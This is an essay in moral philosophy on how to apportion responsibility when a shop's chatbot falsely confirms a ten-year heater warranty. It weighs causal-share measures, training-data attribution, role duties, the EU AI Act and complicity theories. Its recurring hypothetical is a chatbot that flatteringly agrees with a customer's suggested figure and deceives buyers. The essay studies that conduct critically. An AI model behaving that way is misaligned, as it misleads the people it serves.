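The writer and the approver have 0.117 each in the middle column and 0.083 each in the last. Only the shop's internal arrangements differ between the columns. The instruction, the model and the customer's question are the same, so the chance of a false assurance stays at 0.60. A shop that requires a second signature on every instruction, which is usually a sensible precaution, has a larger share than one where any employee can change the bot.

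The habit can also be divided between the raters, who supplied the preference, and the training team, which decided how strongly to amplify it. Both were necessary for the habit to exist. If they count as two parties and the shop as one, the raters and the training team get 0.183 each, while the shop's share falls to 0.167 and the customer's to 0.067. The customer's share drops by a third because of how the investigator described a company the customer had never dealt with.

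Braham and van Hees noticed a similar problem in their own measure. In their example, three firms each pour a different toxin into a river, and each toxin alone would have killed all the fish, so each firm's share is a third. If the first firm then buys the third firm's business and pours in both toxins, counting by firm gives each of the two remaining firms a half. They find this counterintuitive because only who does the pouring has changed. They solve this by counting each action separately and adding up the shares of each firm's actions, which gives the merged firm two thirds and the other firm one third.

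Dividing responsibility by causal share works if people agree on what counts as one action. Toxins are easy to tell apart, but it is less clear whether writing and approving an instruction are two actions or two stages of one. One could also divide the writing into a draft and a revision.

Before anyone can calculate causal shares, someone has to choose which parties to list, and that choice depends on what each party was expected to do. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees discuss a puzzle in which a neighbour promises to water a plant but forgets, and the plant dies. It would have lived if the neighbour had watered it, or if the Queen of England had. People leave the Queen out because nobody expected her to water it. Similarly, an investigator of the heater answer would include the training team's failure to test product claims but not a consumer magazine's, although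 a test by either might have led someone to correct the model. Braham and van Hees accept that no way of drawing up such a list is morally neutral.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

The calculation so far leaves out the people who wrote and selected the training text. Including them would require knowing how the answer would have changed if particular documents had been missing. Retraining a large model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers try to estimate the effect instead, which is called training data attribution.

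One approach uses influence functions, a technique from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017. An influence function estimates how an answer's probability would change if training had given one document slightly more weight. For an answer *a* and a document *d*, it is roughly:

influence of *d* on *a* = g(*a*) · H⁻¹ · g(*d*)

Here g(*a*) is the direction to adjust the model's internal numbers to make the answer more likely, and g(*d*) is the corresponding direction for the document. H describes how sharply the training error rises as the numbers move away from their trained values, and H⁻¹ allows larger movements where the error rises slowly. The influence is positive if learning the document moves the numbers in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

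Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, applies Shapley's averaging to training examples by measuring how much each one improves a model when added to many different collections of other examples. The original method required training a model many times. In 2025, Jiachen Wang and colleagues published a version that needs less computation. It estimates each example's share at every step of a single training run and adds up the results.

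The most direct way to check such estimates is to retrain a model without some of its data and compare the actual change with the predicted one. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found in 2020 that influence functions were fairly accurate for shallow neural networks but often wrong for deeper ones. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues offered an explanation. For neural networks, influence functions are better at predicting the effect of adjusting the finished model to forget the document while keeping its other behaviour much the same. They do not predict well the effect of retraining the model from scratch without the document.

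Researchers now commonly test estimates of each document's influence by training models on different random subsets of the data, each leaving out many documents, and checking whether the estimates correctly rank how the models' outputs will differ. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom reported in 2025 that, for large neural networks, existing estimates often correlated only weakly with the real changes. Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how each example affected the output, and its predictions came very close to the real changes. But they tested it on models much smaller than commercial chatbots, and the calculation has to be repeated for each output.

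The training documents that influence a model's answer are not always the ones that state it. Tyler Chang and colleagues traced factual answers from a model with 8 billion parameters through a training collection of more than 160 billion words and word-pieces. Their influence-based method was the best at finding passages that affected the model's answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. If an investigator searched the training data for "ten-year warranty", the resulting pages might have had little influence on the heater answer.

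Even perfect attribution would leave two difficulties. A document has an effect only if somebody writes it and somebody else keeps it in the training data, so attribution measures only the joint effect of author and curator, as with the shop's writer and approver. The size of that effect also does not indicate whether the author did wrong. The most influential page might come from an honest seller whose heaters really do have a ten-year warranty. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence was typically spread over many passages. A typical author's share in the heater answer would therefore probably be tiny, whether or not the author was honest.

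### The customer's sixth

The main objection to dividing responsibility by causal share is that it assigns some responsibility to blameless people. The customer gets a sixth of the responsibility for asking the shop's own assistant an ordinary question. If the shop paid in proportion to its causal share, it would cover a third of the customer's loss.

A defender of this approach could exclude blameless people and divide the total responsibility among the rest by causal share. But it is odd to use fault to decide who gets a share and then ignore it when setting the size, since fault also comes in degrees. Thompson treats the causal criterion only as a threshold and holds that degrees of responsibility depend on how far a person could have acted otherwise.

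Thompson's distinction between one causal factor among many and an important cause comes from Joel Feinberg. In a 1970 essay, Feinberg describes three reasons for citing one factor rather than another as "the cause": it sheds light on something puzzling (a lantern), it offers the easiest way to change the result (a handle), or it involves a fault (a stain). In the warranty case, people could accept the same table of Shapley values and still cite different causes. A customer baffled by the answer might cite the model's habit of agreeing with people, which most buyers know nothing about. The shop's web manager might cite the instruction, because deleting it takes a minute. Someone looking for a culprit would cite whichever factor involved the worst conduct.

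Braham and van Hees accept much of this. In one of their examples, a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner of war while a senior officer stands by in silence. The soldiers would have obeyed the senior officer if he had countermanded the order. The order and the silence were both necessary for the execution, so the two officers have equal causal shares. But the senior officer is clearly more responsible because he had the authority to stop it. Braham and van Hees conclude that causal shares help distinguish between people only if their conduct was equally culpable, or if "responsibility" just means causal contribution.

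Two marketing agencies that plant false warranty claims for developers to scrape would meet that condition. Suppose one agency plants 200 pages and the other 50, and any 100 pages are enough to change the model's output. Braham and van Hees divide such quantities into equal units, here of 50 pages. The first agency has four units, the second has one, and any two are sufficient, so the shares are 4/5 and 1/5. The smaller agency has a share even though it could neither have changed the output alone nor have prevented the change by staying out. It seems fair to blame the larger agency more.

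Even this comparison can depend on luck. Suppose a third agency plants 200 pages of the same kind and the developer's filter happens to remove them all. Its causal share is zero, although it did exactly what the largest contributor did. Braham and van Hees discuss a similar case, in which a committee member votes for a harmful proposal that already has enough votes to pass. They suggest that the member may still be to blame, because the vote would have been a cause if others had voted differently.

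### Adding beliefs and alternatives

Chockler and Halpern, who developed one of these measures, also define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they could expect their act to have, given what they believed beforehand. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

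Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add what the person could have done instead and how much it would have cost them. They compare the act with each alternative:

degree of blame = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the person believed the bad outcome to be under the act than under the alternative, or zero if they believed it was no more likely. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost them, or zero if it would have cost no more. N is a number greater than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less cost reduces blame. The person's degree of blame is the highest value that any alternative produces. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost can reduce Bob's blame almost to zero.

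Since negligent ignorance is no excuse, the calculation can use the beliefs a person ought to have had. For the shop, that means what it would have learned by testing its bot. Suppose it would have found a chance of 0.60, and that giving the bot the warranty terms would have cut this to 0.05 for $100 of staff time. If N is $1 million, the shop's degree of blame is 0.55 × 0.9999, or about 0.55. A customer who reasonably assumes that the bot reads the warranty from the shop's records has no reason to think that rewording the question would change the answer, so the customer's δ and degree of blame are both zero.

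This fits most people's judgment of the case much better than the Shapley values do. But the choice of N makes a large difference when the alternative is expensive. Suppose the developer could have removed the flattering habit for $200,000, cutting the chance from 0.60 to 0.10. With N at $1 million, the developer's degree of blame is 0.50 × 0.80, or 0.40. With N at $250,000, it is 0.10, while the shop's is still about 0.55. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N depends on the situation and that how far cost should reduce blame is somewhat subjective. Setting the whole $200,000 against one false answer is also misleading, because removing the habit would have protected the customers of every shop that used the model.

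Braham and van Hees also require that the agent had a reasonable alternative less likely to contribute to the outcome, but they decline to assign amounts of responsibility.

Braham and van Hees's condition does not clearly excuse the customer, because the customer could have asked "How long is the warranty?", a reasonable question that would have been less likely to contribute to a false answer. But to keep the analysis simple, they assume that everyone knows which outcome each combination of actions would produce. The customer did not know this, so the account has to include people's beliefs.

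### One rater among thousands

Making blame depend on beliefs creates another difficulty when there are many small contributors. If ten thousand people rate answers for a developer, each can truthfully say that changing their own ratings would have made almost no difference to the model. The 2018 formula therefore gives each of them a degree of blame close to zero, even if they all rewarded answers they knew to be false.

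Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, discuss a case with this structure. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each believes that at least ten others will overfish anyway, so they all overfish and the fish die. Nobody's belief was unreasonable, since it turned out to be true. By the 2018 formula, hardly anyone is to blame, yet the fishermen as a group clearly are.

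Braham and van Hees reach the opposite verdict about herders who ruin a shared pasture. They hold every herder who contributed responsible, because each could reasonably have kept fewer animals and so avoided being a cause of the damage, even if the pasture would have been ruined anyway. Their view seems right for raters who knowingly rewarded falsehoods, but it gives no basis for holding one rater among thousands less responsible than the person who wrote the guidelines for all of them.

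Friedenberg and Halpern instead assess what groups could have done. A group's degree of blame depends on how far its members could have reduced the chance of the outcome by coordinating, and on how hard it would have been to coordinate. If the fishermen have no common language, coordinating is hard and the group's blame is low. Raters who work from home for a contractor and don't know each other's names are in much the same position. The contractor could have changed all their ratings with one email. After assigning a degree of blame to each possible group, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide the blame among individuals.

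In the warranty case, this can bring back the customer's share if we assess every group using what an investigator with the table of chances would know. This assumes that the developer controls the habit, the shop the instruction and the customer the question, and that any of these could have been changed with almost no effort.

| Group | Lowest chance it could have achieved | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
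| Developer | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Shop | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Customer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Developer and shop | 0 | 0.60 |
| Developer and customer | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Shop and customer | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0 | 0.60 |

The Shapley values of these degrees of blame are 0.30 for the developer, 0.20 for the shop and 0.10 for the customer, the same as the causal shares. They match because when changing course is free and everyone has the same information, each group's blame is the part of the chance that would disappear if the group removed its factors. The Shapley value therefore divides this blame in the same way as it divides the chance.

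The customer is excused, then, because the investigator could know things that the customer could not. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs to use, and suggest either those of one of the people involved or society's view of what a reasonable person would believe. With the customer's own reasonable beliefs, the customer's share is again zero. But if each contributor's share is calculated from different beliefs, the shares no longer divide a single total and need not add up to 0.60.

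Dividing responsibility also requires deciding which beliefs are reasonable for whom. A customer can reasonably assume that a shop's bot knows the shop's warranties, but the shop cannot reasonably assume this without checking. The difference comes from what people may expect of a business that answers questions about its own goods, which the causal table does not record.

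## Dividing responsibility by role

One way to divide responsibility starts from what people expect of each role. For example, people expect a shop, but not its customers, to know the warranties on its heaters. Each contributor's role carries duties, and the contributor is responsible for failing to meet them, however much or little the failure affected the outcome.

### Hart's sea captain

H. L. A. Hart illustrated his senses of responsibility with a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship. *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014) lists four: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. The captain had role responsibility before anything went wrong, because the safety of his passengers and crew was his job. On Hart's definition, people have role responsibility when they hold a distinctive place in a social organisation that comes with specific duties, either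 to look after others or to advance the organisation's aims.

A role need not be a formal post. Boxer's chapter in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility* recounts Hart's example of two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Hart reserved "responsibility" for more complex duties that need attention over a long time, so a soldier whose officer orders him to pick up litter has a duty but not a responsibility. A rater who has one minute to choose between two answers is more like the soldier, while the person who writes the guidelines for ten thousand raters has a responsibility in Hart's sense.

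Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* combines role duties with causation. On her account, people are typically blameworthy if they could understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, such as failing to fulfil a duty of their role, and thereby caused harm. In her example, a bank's night guard forgets to check a door and so lets in a burglar. Under the role proposal, the guard would have failed the same duty and owed the bank the same explanation if no burglar had come. Causation affects only whether he must also answer for a theft. Similarly, two testers who skip the same checks answer for the same omission, even if only one of their models misleads anyone.

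Some duties require an effort, and others require a result. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, points out that a captain's responsibility is to get the ship safely to its destination, not just to try. A developer with a duty to run certain tests satisfies it by running them. But if a shop has a duty to see that its customers receive true warranty information, it fails whenever one of them receives false information, however careful the shop was.

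### The argument and what makes a role binding

One can set out the case for the role proposal in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The duties of a position in the chain bind whoever occupies it.
2. Anyone who fails such a duty without a valid excuse answers for the failure, whatever the size of its causal effect.
3. If everyone in the chain performed their duties, the chatbot would not mislead users.
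4. Therefore, whenever the chatbot misleads a user, somebody has failed a duty, and they answer for it unless they have a valid excuse.

The conclusion follows from the premises. An investigator could apply it by finding out what each contributor was required to do and whether they did it, without measuring anyone's influence on the model.

The first premise needs an explanation of why a position binds whoever holds it. The most obvious explanation is consent. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, notes that people can make themselves answerable through a promise or contract, and can become answerable for others' actions by taking a position such as employer, parent or government minister. The shop in the warranty case consented when it accepted the developer's contract.

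Pay strengthens consent because the payer can expect something in return, but it also limits what they can expect. Someone who pays 20 cents for a comparison can't expect three minutes of research. Experts have a duty because others rely on their expertise. The shop can't examine how the developer trained the model, so it depends on the people who can. Unlike the other grounds, law can impose a duty on a firm that never agreed to it and doesn't want it.

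These grounds support stronger duties for some roles than for others. A member of the training team has consented, receives a salary, has expertise and works for a company with legal duties. A rater has little more than a piece rate and a set of guidelines, which are often unclear about what the rater should do.

### What a rater answers for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles raters might have. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about facts or about what their community thinks. Or they may exercise authority, as members of a representative group entitled to decide how the system should behave.

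Coyne's examples show that developers have treated raters differently. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT models to their own preferences. They chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with a soft cut-off of 75%, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, which fits the extension model. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, an approach Coyne classes as evidence. Coyne's example of authority is "jury learning", a 2022 method that lets its users choose which groups' views decide a classifier's output, and in what proportions.

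Each model implies a different job for the rater. Coyne focuses on how developers should design the rating process, not on blaming raters, so the last column of this table is an inference from the distinction between the models.

| Model | The rater's task | When the developer may overrule the rater | What the rater would answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Judge as the designers would | Whenever it disagrees | Following the guidelines faithfully |
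| Evidence | Report what they know, or what their community thinks | After weighing the rating as evidence | Reporting honestly, and admitting when they don't know |
| Authority | Help a representative group decide how the system should behave | Not merely because it disagrees | Deciding fairly, and only on matters the group may settle |

Suppose a product has a two-year warranty, and a rater prefers "yes, ten years" to "no, two years" because the guidelines favour the friendlier answer. Under the extension model, the rater has done the job, and the designers are responsible for the result. Under the evidence model, responsibility depends on what the rater could see. Without the product page, an honest rater would report not knowing which answer is true, and a developer that provides no way to report this is responsible for the missing information. The authority model doesn't suit this question,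 because raters can't decide the length of a warranty by voting.

Coyne recommends the evidence model for factual accuracy and mainly the extension model for style, with a separate rating process for each. The heater comparison combines accuracy and style, since one answer is warmer and the other is true. Separate processes would stop a rater's preference for a warm tone from counting as evidence about the warranty. Coyne acknowledges that someone must still decide how to resolve conflicts between the two sets of ratings. If the resulting model favors warm answers over true ones, the person who decided how to weigh the ratings is more responsible than any of the raters.

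Coyne thinks the extension model tends to leave all the responsibility with the developer. The other two models spread it to some degree, because they give the developer grounds for not interfering with the raters. Coyne warns that developers can abuse this through "responsibility laundering", in which a developer advertises its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while still selecting and correcting them to match its own views. Responsibility then appears to move to the raters, although the developer keeps most of it.

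Vague instructions cause a similar problem. Coyne cites OpenAI's request that raters make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves unclear whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment. It would be unfair to blame raters for performing the wrong role if nobody told them which role they had.

### Developers' rules and usage policies

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks the company's rules above an operator's instructions, and the operator's instructions above the user's. It also directs the model not to flatter users or simply agree with them. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lets operators adjust and restrict what Claude does but not turn it against the users it serves.

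A chatbot can't hold a position in Hart's sense, so when it breaks such a rule, the duty must belong to someone else. It falls most naturally to the training team, which has to train the model to follow the rules and check that it does. Under either company's rules, a shop may ask for a reassuring tone, but the model should still give the true warranty. If the model falsely says ten years, the developer has failed to deliver the behaviour it described.

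Usage policies place duties on operators. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires businesses with customer-facing chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI. According to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, an operator that accepts the policy takes on responsibility for ensuring Claude is used appropriately on its platform. The operator consents to this role, although the developer wrote the terms.

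The two kinds of rules leave much unspecified. "Appropriate use" could mean the shop must test every product claim, or only that it must not run a fraud. A developer and a shop could each read the wording in good faith and conclude that checking the warranty was the other's job.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, assigns duties by role. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* explains that a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. A deployer is, roughly, a business that uses a system under its own authority. The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, on which other firms build their products. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* finds the Act's terms unhelpful because it is important to identify the businesses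 between developer and user that adapt a model for a particular purpose.

A shop that buys a ready-made chatbot is a deployer. If the shop had commissioned the chatbot and launched it under its own brand, it would apparently also be a provider and have more duties, even though the customer would read the same answer.

Many of the Act's duties apply in December 2026, but not the ones for high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed those.

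| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices, including certain manipulative techniques | Providers and deployers | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| Document the model for downstream providers and publish a summary of its training content | Providers of general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| Address large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
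| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Providers of chatbots | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content so that software can detect it | Providers of generative systems | Applies since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | Deployers | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk systems | Mainly providers and deployers | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |

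FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives the 2025 dates. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can now request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. The transparency duties apply whether or not a system counts as high-risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains how these duties are divided between providers and deployers.

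None of the transparency duties requires an answer to be true. A bot can announce that it is an AI, as the Act requires, and then wrongly tell the customer that the heater has a ten-year warranty. The Act requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, and a heater shop's chatbot would not normally be one. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. The postponement of the high-risk rules therefore makes no difference to the heater customer, but it does affect job applicants.

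The ban on manipulative techniques sounds more promising. It covers systems that use subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, techniques that distort people's behaviour, even if nobody intended that effect. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But an instruction to reassure buyers is probably not a purposefully deceptive technique, and one disappointing heater is unlikely to count as significant harm. The list of prohibited practices grew in December 2026, but *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes the additions as covering sexual images of people without their consent and child sexual abuse material, not false product claims.

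Documentation may be the most useful duty here, because it can pass knowledge down the chain. If the developer warned in its documents that the model tends to accept figures users suggest, the shop could no longer claim that it had no way of knowing. Other laws may apply to the shop too, including consumer law on misleading statements by traders, which does not depend on the AI Act's categories.

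### The warranty case by role

In the original warranty case, the role proposal gives plausible results. The training team's job included testing the model for ordinary uses, and the shop's job included giving its customers true information about its goods. Both failed in these duties. The raters followed their guidelines. The customer had no duty to phrase the question neutrally, and so no longer bears the one-sixth share of responsibility from the causal calculation.

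It is less clear whether the curators failed. If their job was to remove illegal and duplicated text, they did it, and the sellers' exaggerated posts stayed in the data because nobody was assigned to remove them.

Under the proposal, the customer can also know whom to approach after people have changed jobs. Gardner notes that the person who has to answer for a failure may not be the one who was assigned the duty beforehand, as when a new Home Secretary has to answer for a predecessor's failure. If the web manager who wrote the shop's instruction has left, the new manager owes the customer an explanation and a correction but does not inherit the blame for the instruction.

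### A failure with every duty performed

Suppose that, after the complaint, the firms define each role's duties better and everyone performs them. Curators discard sites that exaggerate warranties. Raters see the product page and reward true answers. The training team gives the model several hundred questions containing wrong figures, along with pages that give the right figures, and it corrects nearly all of them. A supplier adds a search tool and checks that it finds the pages most similar to a question. The shop uploads its warranty terms and brochures and keeps the instruction to reassure buyers. It then asks the model neutrally worded questions about 200 products, and the model answers all of them correctly.

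A customer then types, "it has ten years, right?" The search tool looks for pages that resemble the question and returns a brochure promising that spare parts for the heater will be available for ten years. It doesn't return the warranty terms. The model, which has only the brochure and an instruction to be reassuring, confirms a ten-year warranty.

This output is deceptive and not a one-off error, because the same thing will tend to happen whenever a customer suggests a hopeful figure that appears somewhere in the brochures. Everyone did their job, but nobody had a duty to test suggested figures together with the search tool. The training team had tested only the figures, and the shop only the tool. Johnson describes the general danger that people who divide a project into parts can miss something between the parts or introduce an error when combining them.

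The third premise of the argument is therefore false for these duties. The shop could also have found the problem in an afternoon, although no one had assigned it that task, so this case differs from one in which nobody could reasonably have tested the combination.

The shop is the only party with all the parts in one place, so it could be given a duty to test the finished bot with leading questions. This would prevent the brochure mistake, but someone thought of the duty only after that mistake had happened, and the next one might involve a translation tool or a seasonal discount. A new office that looked for harmful combinations of parts might find more of them, but it couldn't find them all.

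Another repair is to require a result instead of a list of precautions. If the shop must ensure that customers receive true information about its goods, as Adams's captain must bring the ship home, it failed when the customer read "ten years". Somebody then always answers to the customer. But the shop can fail without having done anything wrong, so establishing that it failed no longer identifies a person who deserves blame. The customer may not mind, particularly if the law also lets the customer claim the whole loss from either firm (joint and several liability), but an investigator looking for fault would learn very little.

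*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that regulators consider each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It cites Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that a party can be coherently accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. In the brochure case, the developer knew most about how the model handles suggested figures, while the shop controlled the brochures and the instruction. If the developer had a duty to pass on its test results, the shop would have both knowledge and control. The shop might still not have thought to combine the tests, but it would have had a much better reason to do so.

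### Who writes the roles

A developer writes its own rules for model behaviour, its usage policy and usually the contract, while a contractor writes the raters' guidelines. If responsibility follows roles, the strongest party in the chain can protect itself by drafting the others' duties broadly and its own narrowly. The developer could state that operators are responsible for every output, then correctly claim that it had done everything its own role required.

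One reply is that a role binds someone only to the extent that its grounds, such as consent and expertise, are present. Consent counts for less when the shop had to accept the contract or go without the model, and a sentence in a contract doesn't give the shop the expertise to inspect a model. On Gardner's account, a contract can also move the consequences of a wrong from one party to another, such as the duty to pay, but it can't remove what he calls basic responsibility, the ability of people to explain their own conduct by giving reasons. The training team would still have to explain why it released the model untested, even if the shop had agreed to pay for the consequences.

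Public law can also override contracts. The AI Act requires model providers to document their models regardless of their contract terms. The Commission has opened a channel for downstream firms to report suspected violations by their model providers, and a tool for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A small firm might still hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

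*Role Responsibility* (Cane, 2016) argues that public, institutional role responsibility rests on authority and power rather than physical and mental capacity. Cane is writing about institutions such as government, but if the idea carries over to firms, the power to define other people's jobs brings a duty to define them properly. A developer would then fail in its own role if it assigned no one to test product claims, or left the testing to a shop that can't do it.

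Given these replies, self-serving roles need not settle who is responsible. Such roles can still do harm, because most disputes never reach a court or regulator, and people otherwise tend to go by what is written down. The objection is strongest for raters, since the AI Act's duties for providers and deployers don't specify what a contractor must pay raters for a comparison or show them on the screen.

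### Contributors without an office

Text authors and users have no role in the chain. Nobody hired the person who joked about a hundred-year warranty, and the customer only wanted to buy a heater. But if only people with roles can be held responsible, a marketing agency that plants false warranty claims for developers to scrape would not be responsible, because it has no role either.

Boxer's extension of Hart covers the agency. She argues that if role responsibility includes every extensive duty that needs care over a long period, then "moral agent" must count as a role, one that every normal adult occupies. Its duties include making sure one's actions comply with morality. The agency failed in that role when it set out to deceive. The person who joked did not fail in it. The seller who exaggerated in 2005 failed in the ordinary role of a trader, but towards different customers.

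This makes the proposal less distinctive. If everyone has a role just by being an adult, saying that people answer for failing the duties of their role is close to saying that they answer for failing their duties. The special duties still explain why the shop owes the customer more than a stranger on a forum does, so this isn't a reason to reject the proposal. But role descriptions can't specify all of a person's duties, because what a moral agent owes to strangers is a question for ethics and isn't set out in any contract.

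Firms may also try to assign users a role with its own duties. A shop's terms might include the line "You agree to verify all answers". This duty is weak on all four grounds. The customer probably never read the line, isn't paid to check answers, has no expertise in warranties, and generally has no legal duty to audit a shop's statements about its own goods. The duty would be stronger for a professional buyer who negotiated the same term for an order of 200 heaters.

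### When following the role is wrong

Suppose the rater's screen shows a product page with a two-year warranty, but the guidelines require raters to always choose the friendlier answer. A rater who chooses "yes, ten years" performs the role perfectly while knowingly rewarding a falsehood. Dividing responsibility by role seems to mean that the rater is not to blame.

A rater's role need not remove their responsibility if "it was my job" has to work as an ordinary defence. Gardner holds that people can explain themselves as rational beings only by offering a justification or an excuse. The guideline gives the rater a reason to choose the friendlier answer, but the chance that customers will rely on what the model learns is a stronger reason against it, so the job does not justify the choice. As an excuse, the job is only a plea of pressure. Boxer's wider role supports the same conclusion, since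 a rater remains a moral agent at work.

This reply has limits. Organisations depend on people doing their jobs even when they would have decided differently, and a rater who ignores every guideline they dislike makes the ratings useless. If a guideline is merely clumsy, it is usually enough to follow it and report the problem. The case for refusing is much stronger when the role requires a rater to mark an answer they know is false as the better one.

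Even then, the rater shares the fault with the person whose job was to write the guidelines. That person did it badly, and could have avoided the problem by adding that raters should never choose a friendly answer they know to be false.

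## Holding the participants jointly responsible

A rater who knowingly rewards a false answer and the person who wrote the guideline are both at fault, and each can be fully at fault. Suppose several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a car. If they divided the responsibility, each additional person would reduce the others' share, which seems wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* takes this example from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who concludes that every participant is fully responsible, except for people such as a teenager whom the others coerced. Feinberg and Larry May hold a mob's leaders more responsible than its reluctant followers. This view doesn't require a fixed total of responsibility to divide among them.

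People also seem to be responsible for more than their own contribution. *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2011) describes three conspirators who each stab a man and run off. He would have survived any two of the wounds, but the three together kill him. Charging each attacker only with assault would leave out the man's death.

### Kutz on doing one's part

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz explains such cases by what the participants intended. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), he argues that an agent who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable in some form for that wrong. The agent must have what Kutz calls a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something a group is doing. If one friend buys the cheese for a picnic and another buys the wine, each makes a purchase alone, but both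 can say "we had a picnic". Similarly, each attacker can say "we killed him" and is accountable for the killing.

Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine's account of a talk by Kutz, gives the figures as 1,000 aircraft and 8,000 crewmen. Just as many people would have died if 999 aircraft had flown, so each crewman could truthfully say that he made no difference and had no control over the result. Kutz holds them all accountable anyway, because each intended to do his part in the raid.

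Accountability here is broader than blame. Kutz thinks the right response to a participant depends on the relationships between the people involved. Levine would not accuse an individual crewman of homicide, but would expect regret and self-scrutiny from him that nobody expects of someone who stayed at home in Iowa. Levine also stresses that complicity adds to a person's other responsibility, so someone who directly causes a harm still answers for that as well.

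The Dresden example shows that people can be accountable for harm even when their own acts made no difference to it. It doesn't show that they can be accountable for harm they did not help to cause, because under the NESS test an act can be a cause even when the other acts would have been enough. In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) goes further and argues that in criminal law an accomplice need not have contributed causally to the crime, and that in a particular case it is enough that the help could have contributed.

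Kutz's account is plausible for people who plan a deception together. Suppose a marketing agency plants 200 pages of false warranty claims for developers to scrape, and a developer's filter happens to remove the 40 that one employee wrote. That employee's pages caused nothing, but the employee was as much a part of the scheme as the others, which a causal share of zero seems to miss. The account is less useful if the 40 pages came from a rival agency working on its own. The rival shared no plan with anyone whose pages got through, so it is responsible only for its own attempt.

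### Which project the contributors shared

The six contributors to the heater answer did not plan it together. Whether Kutz's account applies to them depends on how one describes what they were doing, as it does in his example of a company that sells land mines to countries in the Third World. In Lawson's retelling, an engineer at the company designs control modules. He intends to do his part in producing whatever the company sells, but he does not intend to do his part in selling land mines. Kutz still holds him accountable, though less so than the vice-president for sales, who can't do her job without promoting the mines.

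| Description of the shared project | Who intentionally takes part in it |
|---|---|
| Building a chatbot | Raters, data curators and the training team |
| Releasing a chatbot whose product claims nobody has tested | Members of the training team who know that the tests are missing |
| Selling heaters with a bot that agrees with customers' mistakes | Shop staff who know how the bot behaves |
| Misleading customers about warranties | Nobody in the original case |

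Raters and engineers intend to help build a chatbot, which is not wrong in itself. They would be responsible for the heater answer only if people who join a harmless project are responsible for any harm it later causes. Levine comes close to accepting this. In his view, someone who buys shares in a company whose negligence kills people has a moral problem even if they had no reason to suspect the company. That may be a good reason for a shareholder to feel regret and support reform, but not for blaming a rater who had one minute per comparison and no product page.

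The second row describes something the training team can be held responsible for. An engineer who asked for time to test the product claims and kept working after the manager refused knew what the team was releasing. On Kutz's account, the engineer is therefore accountable for the release together with the manager, even if the developer would have released the model the same day without that engineer's work.

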